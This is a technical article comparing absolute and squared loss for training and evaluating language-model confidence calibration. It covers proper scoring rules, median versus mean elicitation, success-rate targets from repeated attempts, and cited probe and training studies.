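# Absolute and squared loss in the calibration of language model confidence

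## Confidence, correctness and the two losses

A language model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Its confidence is calibrated if, among all answers with a given confidence, the share that are correct equals that confidence. For example, a model that answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer is calibrated if 70 answers are correct, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 90 are.

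Developers train a model's confidence, and evaluators score it, by measuring how far it lies from some record of whether the model's answers were correct. They can square this distance (the squared or L2 loss) or use it unchanged (the absolute or L1 loss). The choice affects which confidence scores best. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a confidence of 70% gives the lowest expected squared loss, but a confidence of 100% gives the lowest expected absolute loss.

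Let q be the confidence, a number between 0 and 1, and let Z be the correctness of the answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration means that P(Z = 1 | q = v) = v for every value v that q takes. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses essentially the same formula.

Current models miss this standard through both overconfidence and underconfidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model's mean confidence on them was 0.617, and it solved 9, a rate of 0.103. Part of that gap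 may come from the design, since choosing problems for their high estimates tends to select overestimates. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, also found overconfidence on questions the model did not choose. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested models on naming a text's author. It reports a mean confidence of 43% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash against an accuracy of 5%, while Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, with 14.9% against 16.9%.

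### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways. They can ask the model to state it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 on each multiple-choice question. Researchers can also read confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), for instance by having the model judge its own answer "True" or "False" and taking the probability of "True". Or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this for models that forecast news events.

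All three methods yield a number between 0 and 1, and the arithmetic of the losses is the same for each.

### Pointwise loss and expected loss

A loss compares the confidence with a target, T. The target may be the correctness label of one answer, the share of several attempts at a question that succeeded, or a blend of the two. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) sets out these options for training. The target may also be a grade between 0 and 1 from a person or another model.

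The pointwise loss is the penalty for a single answer:

- absolute loss: |q − T|
- squared loss: (q − T)²

When the target is the correctness label (T = Z), the average squared loss is called the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer has an absolute loss of 0.3 and a squared loss of 0.09, while a wrong answer has an absolute loss of 0.7 and a squared loss of 0.49. The wrong answer's loss is therefore a little over twice the right answer's under absolute loss, but more than five times as large under squared loss. Almost all the differences between the two losses arise because squared loss penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones.

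The expected loss is the average of the pointwise loss over outcomes and questions. For the model that says "70%" 100 times and is right 70 times, the averages are

- absolute: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42
- squared: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The second figure is smaller only because squaring shrinks any number between 0 and 1, so the difference is not evidence that the squared loss is more lenient.

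A perfectly calibrated model still incurs a loss when its confidence is strictly between 0 and 1. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, explains why with the same figure of 0.7. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence between 0 and 1 always differs from the answer's label. If a model gives ten answers at 0.7 and seven are right, the set is perfectly calibrated, but the confidence differs from the label by 0.3 for each right answer and 0.7 for each wrong one.

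### One label, the true probability, or the average accuracy

The "error" of a confidence can refer to any of three comparisons, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from switching between them.

The simplest comparison is between the confidence and the label Z of a single answer. Anyone who can grade the answer can make this comparison, and the 0.42 and 0.21 above are both averages of losses computed this way.

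Another compares q with p, the probability that the answer is correct. This is usually the comparison we want, but we can't make it on real questions. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, we never see the true probability, only labels that equal it on average.

The value of p also depends on what information the confidence may use. Before a model starts work on a question, p is the chance that it will solve it. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of correct answers the model would give if it answered the same question infinitely often. Once the model has written an answer, p should rise or fall with how sound the reasoning looks, which is why Finlay and colleagues train separate confidences for the two moments. An observer with full knowledge of the question and the answer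 would know whether the answer is right, so p would be 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues describe the ideal confidence in a single written answer this way. A real model has less information, so p can fall between 0 and 1.

The remaining comparison, which defines calibration, is between q and the average accuracy of all answers with the same confidence. Calibration error is the average of this gap over the different levels of confidence. The comparisons with Z and p calculate a loss for each answer and then average the losses, while calibration error averages the labels before comparing them with q. In the opening example, the model's confidence is 0.3 too low on each of 70 right answers and 0.7 too high on each of 30 wrong ones. These errors total 21 in each direction, so they cancel when the labels are averaged first.

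The three can differ more visibly when the 100 questions vary in difficulty. Suppose 50 are easy, with p = 0.9, and 50 are hard, with p = 0.5. The expected number of right answers is 45 + 25 = 70, and the model still gives a confidence of 0.7 on every question.

| A confidence of 0.7 compared with | Mean absolute difference | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| the label of each answer (Z) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
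| the probability of correctness of each answer (p) | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| the average accuracy of all answers at 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet it assigns the same confidence to easy and hard questions. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor that always gives the overall average is calibrated, even if it is of little use. A better model would assign 0.9 to the easy questions and 0.5 to the hard ones. Its calibration error would also be zero, so calibration error does not distinguish the two models. Its expected squared loss against the labels, however, would be 0.17 instead of 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is exactly the squared distance between the first model's confidence and p. The remaining 0.17 is due to chance in the outcomes, and no confidence based on the same information can reduce it.

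The same confusion occurs in published results. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 questions and called Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because of its Brier score of 0.103, which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched to three decimals. But the Brier score compares each confidence with a single label, so it also falls when a model answers more questions correctly and gives those answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. When its confidence was compared with its average accuracy, Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four of the benchmark's question categories. It may well be the most useful of the 15 models to ask for a confidence, but its Brier score does not show that it is the best calibrated.

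A group can also be too small for its average to mean much. Khaitan and colleagues sorted their 87 conjectures into bands by stated confidence. Eight fell between 0.80 and 0.89, with a mean confidence of 0.825, and the model solved three of them. The band from 0.90 upward held one conjecture, at 0.90, which the model failed to solve. The accuracy of that band is therefore 0 and its gap 0.90, but with one member in the group this "average accuracy" is simply a label under another name. (How to choose such bands, and what they do to the estimate, is a matter for measurement on a test set.)

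The labels L1 and L2 add to the confusion because writers use them for both pointwise losses and calibration errors. The expected calibration error (ECE), which most papers report, is an L1 measure because it averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy. But it differs from the expected absolute loss. In the table above, ECE is 0 and the expected absolute loss is 0.42. An argument against training on absolute loss therefore does not, by itself, count against reporting ECE.

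### Mean and median

Five graders score the same answer 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean grade is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, and the median, or middle grade, is 0.8.

Suppose one number has to stand for all five grades. The squared distances to the grades add up to 0.34 for the mean, 0.7, and 0.39 for the median, 0.8, so the mean has the smaller squared loss. The absolute distances add up to 1.0 for the mean and 0.9 for the median, so the median has the smaller absolute loss. In general, the mean minimises the expected squared loss, and the median minimises the expected absolute loss. If a list has two middle values, any number between them minimises the absolute loss.

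The result is old and applies to forecasts of every kind. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates it by simulating a volatile asset price and scoring three forecasters on 100,000 predictions. One knew how the simulation worked and always predicted the true mean. A pessimist predicted 0.05 every day, and an optimist always predicted 5. Under squared error, the informed forecaster easily beat the pessimist, 5.07 to 7.61. Under absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better, 0.96 to 0.97, because the price was usually low with occasional large jumps, so its median was well below its mean. The optimist did badly on both. When the informed forecaster used the same knowledge to predict the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86.

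*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) argues that it is incoherent to collect means from conflict forecasters and then score them by absolute error, since a forecaster who had known about the scoring would have reported a median. This matters most when the distribution is lopsided, as it can be for right-or-wrong labels. The labels in the opening example are 70 ones and 30 zeros, so their mean is 0.7 and their median is 1.

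### Kinds of noise

So far we have assumed that the labels are accurate and plentiful. In practice, the target T is a noisy proxy for what the confidence is supposed to estimate, and the noise has several sources.

Whether a model answers a question correctly is partly a matter of chance, even when the marking is perfect. A model that solves a question seven times in ten will still sometimes fail, and a single failure reveals little about the other attempts. Yang and colleagues found that the model's success rate over many samples could be anywhere from 0 to 1 on questions where the one answer they sampled was wrong. The amount of chance in a single outcome depends heavily on the questions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the mean squared gap between one label and the success rate was 0.054 for the model Qwen3-8B. The gap would be 0.21 if the success rate were 0.7 on every question,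 so the model must succeed nearly always or nearly never on most of these problems.

Repeating the attempt gives a better estimate of the true success rate, but the number of repeats in a training run is limited. Four attempts can only produce measured rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so they cannot exactly match a true rate of 0.7.

Wrong labels, by contrast, can bias the average itself, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. They arise easily when software grades the answers. Sarfati and colleagues give the example of a model that replies "the FBI" when the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A checker that compares the text literally will fail this correct answer, and looser text-matching rules can pass incorrect ones. The researchers instead used a language model as the judge, which reduces such errors but adds the judge's own mistakes.

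Finally, stray grades, like the 0.2 among the five above, affect the median less than the mean. If that grader had given 0 instead, the mean would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.66 and the median would have stayed at 0.8. This stability helps if the 0.2 was a mistake, but if the grader saw a real flaw that the other four missed, using the median discards the most informative of the five grades.

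## One right-or-wrong outcome: what each loss rewards

Suppose a model answers one question with confidence q, and a checker marks the answer without error. The label Z is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. To find the best q under each loss, we average the loss over the two possible labels.

### The two expected losses

A right answer has an absolute loss of 1 − q, and a wrong answer has an absolute loss of q. The expected absolute loss is

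p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

For a fixed chance p of being correct, the expected absolute loss is a straight line in the stated confidence q, with slope 1 − 2p. The line falls when p is above 1/2, so the best confidence is 1, and rises when p is below 1/2, so the best confidence is 0. The best confidence is therefore 1 whether an answer has a 51% or a 99% chance of being correct. When p is exactly 1/2, the line is flat, and every confidence has an expected loss of 0.5.

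The expected squared loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance in the outcome and does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the best confidence is p.

For an answer with p = 0.7, three possible confidences give these expected losses:

| Confidence | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
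|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If two models are each right on 70% of their answers, absolute loss ranks one that always claims certainty above one that honestly says 70%. Raising the confidence on 100 such answers from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the absolute loss by 0.1 on each of the 70 right answers and raises it by 0.1 on each of the 30 wrong ones, so the total falls by 4. The total keeps falling at the same rate until confidence reaches 1. Under squared loss, the step from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.05 on each right answer and raises it by 0.15 on each wrong one, so the total rises by 1.

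The effect is large enough to matter for models as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated about 98% confidence in the audit described earlier but was right about 82% of the time. If it had given exactly 98% on every answer, its expected absolute loss would have been 0.19. Lowering its confidence to 82%, to match its accuracy, would have raised that loss to 0.30 but reduced its expected squared loss from 0.17 to 0.15.

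### Proper losses, and a repair for the absolute loss

A loss is proper if, for every p, no confidence has a lower expected loss than p itself, and strictly proper if every other confidence has a higher one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not improve by cheating. Squared loss is strictly proper. Lai, Gross and Shen (2012) note in *Evaluating probability forecasts* that absolute loss is not proper.

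Properness also matters when forecasters are honest. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, describes two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who predict many events, each with probability p. Alice believes the correct value and Babur believes another. Under a strictly proper loss, Alice has the lower average loss in the long run. Under absolute loss, she can do worse. If p is 0.7 and Babur believes it is 0.9, his expected loss is 0.34 and hers is 0.42. A language model is in a similar position, since training moves its parameters towards a lower loss whether or not the resulting confidence is accurate.

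Models that state confidence in words or digits choose it from a list of tokens, and p may fall between two of them. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that, with a version of the Brier score adapted to tokens, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to p.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2019), in *Properization*, give a general method for making an improper loss proper. The method replaces the stated confidence q with the report that would have the lowest expected loss if q were the true probability, then scores that report. For absolute loss, it replaces any confidence of 1/2 or more with 1 and any lower confidence with 0. The resulting loss is 0 if the replacement matches the label and 1 otherwise. This is the zero-one loss, and its average is the error rate.

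The repaired loss is proper because the scoring already rounds every report to 0 or 1, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. But it is not strictly proper, because it doesn't reward reporting the exact probability. With p = 0.7, confidences of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have an expected loss of 0.3. Brehmer and Gneiting defend the error rate against blog posts that call it improper, but agree that it has serious limitations as a measure of performance.

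### A guess drawn at random

Absolute loss can also be read as a chance of error. Suppose we declare an answer "right" with probability q, the model's confidence, and "wrong" otherwise. This random verdict is mistaken with probability 1 − q if the answer is right and q if it is wrong. These are the two absolute losses, so the expected absolute loss is the chance that the verdict is mistaken.

If 70% of answers are right, someone who labels each answer "right" at random with probability 0.7 is mistaken 42% of the time. Someone who labels every answer "right" is mistaken only 30% of the time, which is why absolute loss favours a confidence of 1. Lane cites an author who classes mean absolute error as a "bad" metric because it measures the performance of a classifier that chooses at random according to its confidence, and ignores how serious different mistakes are.

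The same problem arises when developers reward a model for sampled choices. *SanSi* (2026) considers a model that assigns probabilities to several options, draws one, and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Because this is linear in the model's probabilities, the reward trains the model to choose the right answer but not to report accurate probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

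Both works describe correcting the reward by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the option it drew. A confident guess then earns a smaller reward if it is right and a larger penalty if it is wrong. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, changes the probability of each sampled choice in proportion to its reward. When the only options are "right" and "wrong", the plain reward gives an average gradient of 2p − 1 for the confidence q. This gradient has the same sign at every q, so it drives q to 0 or 1. With the subtraction, the average gradient is 2(p − q), which is zero at q = p.

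In general, the corrected gradient is half the gradient of the Brier score summed over the options. *Narrow Decision Models* nevertheless trains directly on a proper loss, because when the correct label is known, this reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

### Which losses elicit a mean and which a median

For a right-or-wrong label, p is the mean of Z. A loss therefore recovers the probability of correctness if its expected value is lowest at the mean. Gneiting sets out which losses do this for targets of any kind, crediting the result to the statistician Savage (1971). Subject to some smoothness conditions, they are the losses of the form

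φ(T) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(T − q)

where φ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upward or is straight, and φ′ is its slope. If we draw the tangent to φ at q, the loss is the height of φ above that tangent at the target T. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives (q − T)², the squared loss.

The mean minimises such a loss because q affects the expected loss only through the tangent to φ drawn at q. The higher this tangent is at the mean target, the lower the expected loss. A tangent to a convex function never rises above the function, so its height at the mean is greatest when it touches φ there, which happens when q equals the mean. If φ has no straight segments, every other q gives a higher expected loss.

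The losses that elicit a median are, up to a constant factor, |g(q) − g(T)| for some function g that never decreases. The absolute loss is the case g(x) = x. With a right-or-wrong label, the expected value of any such loss is a straight line in g(q), so it is still lowest at one end of the confidence range unless p is exactly 1/2. Rescaling the confidence before taking the absolute difference therefore does not help.

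Penalising overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence doesn't help either. Suppose the absolute loss is multiplied by 0.8 when the confidence is too high and by 0.2 when it is too low. According to Gneiting, this loss elicits the 20% quantile, the value with a fifth of the distribution below it, rather than the median. For a right-or-wrong label, that quantile is still 0 or 1. The best confidence now switches from 0 to 1 at p = 0.8 instead of 1/2, so it is 0 for an answer with p = 0.7.

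Other powers of the distance fall between these cases. Brehmer and Gneiting derive the best report for any power s above 1 as part of a longer example:

q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(s − 1)))

With p = 0.7, the best confidence is 0.84 for a power of 1.5, exactly 0.7 for a power of 2, and 0.60 for a power of 3. Powers below 2 reward overconfidence, and powers above 2 reward hedging towards 1/2.

Squared loss is the only power of distance that is proper, but other functions of distance are proper too. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that a loss based on distance is proper for a right-or-wrong label when its slope at distance t, divided by t, is the same at t and at 1 − t. For example, the loss 4t³ − 3t⁴ meets this condition. If the target can also take values between 0 and 1, as a grade can, squared loss and its constant multiples are the only losses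 based on distance alone that elicit the mean.

### Squared loss is one choice among several

The best-known alternative is log loss, which is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is also lowest at q = p. The formula above gives log loss when φ(x) = x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x).

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain how the Brier score and log loss differ. If each user acts on an answer only when the confidence passes some threshold, a proper loss amounts to a weighted average of the losses of users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

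This affects the ranking of imperfect models. Suppose p is 0.95 and two models assign confidences of 0.80 and 0.999. The model at 0.999 ranks better under squared loss, where its expected loss exceeds the minimum by only 0.002, compared with 0.023 for the model at 0.80. The model at 0.80 ranks better under log loss, with an excess of 0.09 compared with 0.15, because a confidence of 0.999 leaves a probability of only 0.001 for being wrong, when one answer in twenty is wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data, so properness alone cannot determine which loss to use.

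*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar choice in designing a reward for stated confidence, which it averages over users with different tolerances for risk. If those tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average is a Brier-type reward. Another spread gives a reward resembling log loss. Log loss has no upper limit, which can make it fail as a training reward. This problem is relevant to the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

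### Is absolute loss easier to interpret?

Absolute loss is attractive because it has the same units as the confidence. An average loss of 0.42 means the confidence was 42 percentage points from the label on average. This simplicity may explain why, as *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) notes, people have rediscovered the measure many times under different names.

Absolute loss is easy to state but can be hard to interpret, because different models can have the same loss. A calibrated model that always gives 70% confidence has an expected absolute loss of 0.42. So does a model that always gives 58% and is always right, and so does one that always gives 100% and is wrong 42% of the time. Squared loss also combines accuracy with calibration, but a model cannot lower its expected squared loss by moving its confidence away from p. Taking the square root of the average squared loss puts it in the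 same units as confidence and doesn't change how models rank. For the 70% model, the root is about 0.46. Lane notes that this root is also an upper bound on the calibration error.

Absolute loss is easier to defend when the models are already calibrated. Among answers given confidence q, a share q are then correct, so the expected absolute loss is 2q(1 − q) and the expected squared loss is q(1 − q). Since the first is always twice the second, the two losses rank calibrated models identically. In the earlier example of easy and hard questions, the model that tells them apart therefore also does better under absolute loss, with 0.34 against 0.42. But an evaluator rarely knows in advance that the models are calibrated, and an overconfident model that claims certainty on every question beats both calibrated models under absolute loss, with a score of 0.30.

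Absolute loss gives the right answer if we only want the more likely outcome. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) observes that the median of a right-or-wrong label is also its mode, or most probable value. If a system must accept or reject each answer, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it should accept when p is above 1/2 and reject when p is below 1/2. The confidence that minimises expected absolute loss is 1 when the system should accept and 0 when it should reject, and the confidence that minimises expected squared loss rounds to the same values.

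The two losses can lead to different decisions when the two kinds of error carry different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 9 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting a right one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the rule for such cases, which here puts the threshold for accepting at 0.9. An answer with p = 0.7 has an expected penalty of 2.7 if we accept it and 0.7 if we reject it. We would correctly reject the answer at a confidence of 0.7, but we would accept it at a confidence of 1, which minimises expected absolute loss.

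## Repeated attempts: learning a success rate

A single label is a noisy estimate of p. Developers can get a better target by having the model attempt the question k times and using its success rate S, the share of correct attempts.

A success rate is a suitable target for confidence that a model gives before it answers. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026) elicits this kind of confidence by asking the model for its percentage chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly. The model answers the question in a separate prompt, so the probability p is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds.

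### More attempts under squared loss

Suppose the attempts are independent, each is correct with probability p, and the checker makes no mistakes. Then S has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. To find the expected squared loss, we write the error q − S as (q − p) + (p − S) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because S equals p on average and q does not depend on how the attempts turn out. The expected squared loss is therefore

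(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/k

With k = 1, this is the formula for a single label. More attempts shrink the second term, the noise floor, which is the loss that remains when q = p. For p = 0.2, the floor falls from 0.16 with one attempt to 0.016 with ten, but the best confidence is 0.2 in both cases.

Squared loss therefore does not need repeated attempts to recover p. With one attempt at each of many questions, a developer estimates the same quantity from noisier targets. It also makes no difference whether we take the squared loss against the average label S or average the k separate squared losses. The average of the separate losses is (q − S)² + S(1 − S), and the extra term does not depend on q.

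With absolute loss, repeated attempts help only if we average the labels first and then take the distance |q − S|, where S is the average. If we instead average the k separate losses, we get S(1 − q) + (1 − S)q. Its expected value is the same straight line in q as for one attempt, so the best confidence is still 0 or 1, however large k is.

### The median of a success rate

The expected value of |q − S| is lowest when q is the median of S. With p = 0.2, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8 for one attempt, 0.64 for two and 0.512 for three. All three are above one half, so the median is 0 in each case. With four attempts, the chance of no success drops to 0.41 and the chance of at most one success is 0.82, so the median is one success in four, or 0.25.

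| Attempts (k) | Best confidence, squared loss | Best confidence, absolute loss | Noise floor, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |

Under absolute loss, the best confidence approaches p unevenly as the number of attempts k grows. It is exactly right at five attempts but too low again at eight, where kp is 1.6 and the median number of successes is 1, which gives a confidence of 0.125. The error shrinks in the long run because the median number of successes is always kp rounded up or down to a whole number, so the median share of successes is within 1/k of p. With 100 attempts, the gap is less than 0.01 for any p.

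The rarer success is, the more attempts it takes for the best confidence under absolute loss to rise above 0. The median stays at 0 as long as the probability that all k attempts fail is more than one half. With ten attempts, the best confidence is therefore 0 for any p below about 6.7% and, by symmetry, 1 for any p above about 93.3%. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, the best confidence stays at 0 until the fourteenth attempt. A user who can check answers may well want to know that the model sometimes solves such a question, since fourteen attempts have about an even chance of producing a right answer.

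### Questions the predictor cannot tell apart

So far, p has been the success rate on one question. In practice, a predictor gives similar confidences to questions that look similar to it, even if the model's success rates on them differ. Suppose the model's success rate is 0 on 60% of the questions in a group and 0.9 on the other 40%. If the predictor cannot distinguish the two kinds of question, it has to give them all the same confidence.

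The best confidence under squared loss is the average success rate, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Under absolute loss, the best confidence is 0, because at least 60% of the measured success rates are 0 no matter how many attempts the model makes. If the proportions were reversed, with 60% of questions at 0.9, the best confidence would be 0.54 under squared loss and would approach 0.9 under absolute loss as k grew.

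More attempts reduce the chance variation within each question, but not the differences between questions. In the original example, the lowest achievable squared loss is 0.230 with one attempt per question and still 0.194 with unlimited attempts. Only better information about the questions can reduce it further. A predictor that could tell the two types apart would assign 0 and 0.9, and with enough attempts both losses would be lowest at about those values.

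The number a user needs depends on the decision. Someone who wants to know how many of 100 such questions the model will get right on the first attempt needs the mean, which gives 36. A user also needs the mean to decide whether an attempt is worth its cost. If each attempt costs 1 and a right answer is worth 4, one attempt per question earns 0.36 × 4 − 1 = 0.44 on average, but a confidence of 0 would imply that trying loses money.

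The median is better for a user who wants to guess the success rate of a random question from the group and cares only about how many percentage points the guess is off. A guess of 0, the median, is off by 36 points on average, and a guess of 0.36, the mean, is off by 43.

Neither number is enough for planning several attempts at each question, which requires knowing how success rates vary across questions. If every question had a success rate of 0.36, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer about 99% of the time. In this group, they do so only 40% of the time, because the model never solves the other 60% of questions.

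### Predicting success rates in practice

Yang and colleagues tested how well predictors can estimate success rates for three open models, on seven datasets of factual, mathematical and exam questions. They sampled 100 answers per question and used the share that were correct as the target. With that many samples, the measured rate is within about 10 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time, even when the true rate is 0.5, where the noise is greatest.

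They trained linear probes to predict this target from the model's activations before it wrote an answer. The loss was log loss with the success rate in place of a label:

−S log q − (1 − S) log(1 − q)

Since this is linear in S, its expected value depends only on the mean of S. The expected value is therefore lowest at q = p for any number of attempts, as with squared loss.

The researchers compared the probes with random numbers, with the model's stated confidence, and with the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer the question. They also recalibrated the stated confidence using isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to success rate. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the mean squared differences from the measured success rate were as follows.

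| Method | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.264 |
| Stated confidence | 0.272 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.081 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.170 | 0.325 | 0.244 |
| Probe | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

The probe did best for two of the models, but recalibrated stated confidence beat it for gpt-oss-20b. Random numbers are also a weak baseline. Always giving Olmo's average accuracy on TriviaQA as the confidence would score about 0.19, better than Olmo's stated confidence but much worse than the probe. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B's probe scored 0.157, worse than the roughly 0.13 it would have scored by always giving the model's average accuracy.

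Probes also transferred poorly between subjects. Olmo answers 93% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly but only 2% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. A probe trained on GSM8K had a squared error of 0.60 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained on questions like those in SimpleQA.

Training needed far fewer samples than evaluation. On both datasets, probes trained with ten answers per question did about as well as those trained with 100. This fits the mathematics above, since noise in the targets averages out over many questions and does not move the best confidence away from p.

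However, an evaluator with only one answer per question can choose the wrong method. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stated confidence was slightly more accurate than the probe when judged against 100 answers per question, but the probe scored better in 12.3% of simulations with one answer per question. With k ≥ 2 answers per question, evaluators can remove the noise floor from the score by subtracting S(1 − S)/(k − 1), which equals p(1 − p)/k on average. This correction is the same for every method, so it does not change their ranking.

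Yang and colleagues also used the predicted rates to forecast whether at least one of several attempts would succeed. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the probe's squared error for 64 attempts was 0.013, compared with 0.154 when the correctness of one sampled answer was used as the confidence. But the probe's forecasts, averaged over a whole dataset, often differed from the actual success curve. This may be partly because the probe gives an average confidence to questions with very different success rates, as in the 60/40 example.

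### When the evidence changes

A model's success rate on a question also depends on the evidence it has. For example, a doctor's notes may leave a diagnosis uncertain until a biopsy result arrives. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to adjust their confidence as the evidence changes. They paired each question with several sets of evidence, sampled ten answers for each pair, and used the success rate as the target, with the same log loss as above. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to answering now instead of seeking more information.

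They also proved that the squared error splits into two parts. Suppose a question has m sets of evidence, with confidence q_s and success probability p_s for set s, and averages q̄ and p̄ over all the sets. Then the mean of (q_s − p_s)² is

(q̄ − p̄)² + (1/2m²) Σ [(q_t − q_s) − (p_t − p_s)]²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of evidence sets s and t. The term (q̄ − p̄)² is the error in the question's average confidence. The sum measures whether confidence changes by as much as the success probability when the evidence changes.

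Suppose the model diagnoses a patient correctly 10% of the time without the biopsy result and 90% of the time with it. A confidence of 0.5 in both cases matches the average success rate, but the squared error is 0.16, all of it from failing to respond to the evidence. Calibration cannot detect this failure, because the answers given 50% confidence are correct half the time. Confidences of 0.2 and 1 respond correctly to the evidence but are 0.1 too high in both cases, so the squared error of 0.01 comes entirely from the average being too high. Squared error can be split into these two parts because squaring makes the cross terms cancel. Absolute error has no equivalent split.

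Li and colleagues tested four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. Their method had the lowest squared error in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, 20–60% below the error of the model's untrained confidence. Much of this gain came from correcting the overall level of confidence. The method's error was only 5–28% lower than that of Platt scaling, which rescales confidences without changing their order. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions, the error was 0.268 before training, 0.134 after Platt scaling and 0.107 after full training.

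Rescaling could not teach the model which evidence mattered. On MuSiQue questions that required three facts in sequence, a model given only the first two facts answered correctly 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence on these questions from 0.71 to 0.16.

Ten answers per target were enough for this comparison because the noise floor was at most 0.008, while the trained models' average errors were around 0.1. The training generalised less well to real hospital cases. After training on the exam questions, Qwen3.5-9B had a squared error of 0.167 on these cases, worse than the 0.124 it had before training, although training improved its ranking of the cases.

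### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model's own reasoning and answer are also evidence about whether it is right. CALIBER, the training method of Finlay and colleagues, therefore has the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. It trains the first on the success rate over several attempts and the second on whether the particular answer is correct, using squared loss for both. DCPO also uses the success rate over a group of attempts in its reward target.

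Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on a question. Half its solutions look sound and are right 90% of the time, while the other half look shaky and are right 10% of the time. The best confidence is 0.5 before reasoning, and 0.9 or 0.1 afterwards. If we trained the confidence after reasoning on the success rate across eight attempts, the best values would instead be 0.55 and 0.45, because each solution is only one of the eight attempts averaged to make its target.

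The opposite mismatch, training the earlier confidence on the correctness of one answer, does less harm under squared loss. It still leads to 0.5, though with noisier targets. Under absolute loss, it would lead to 0 or 1 unless the success rate were exactly one half.

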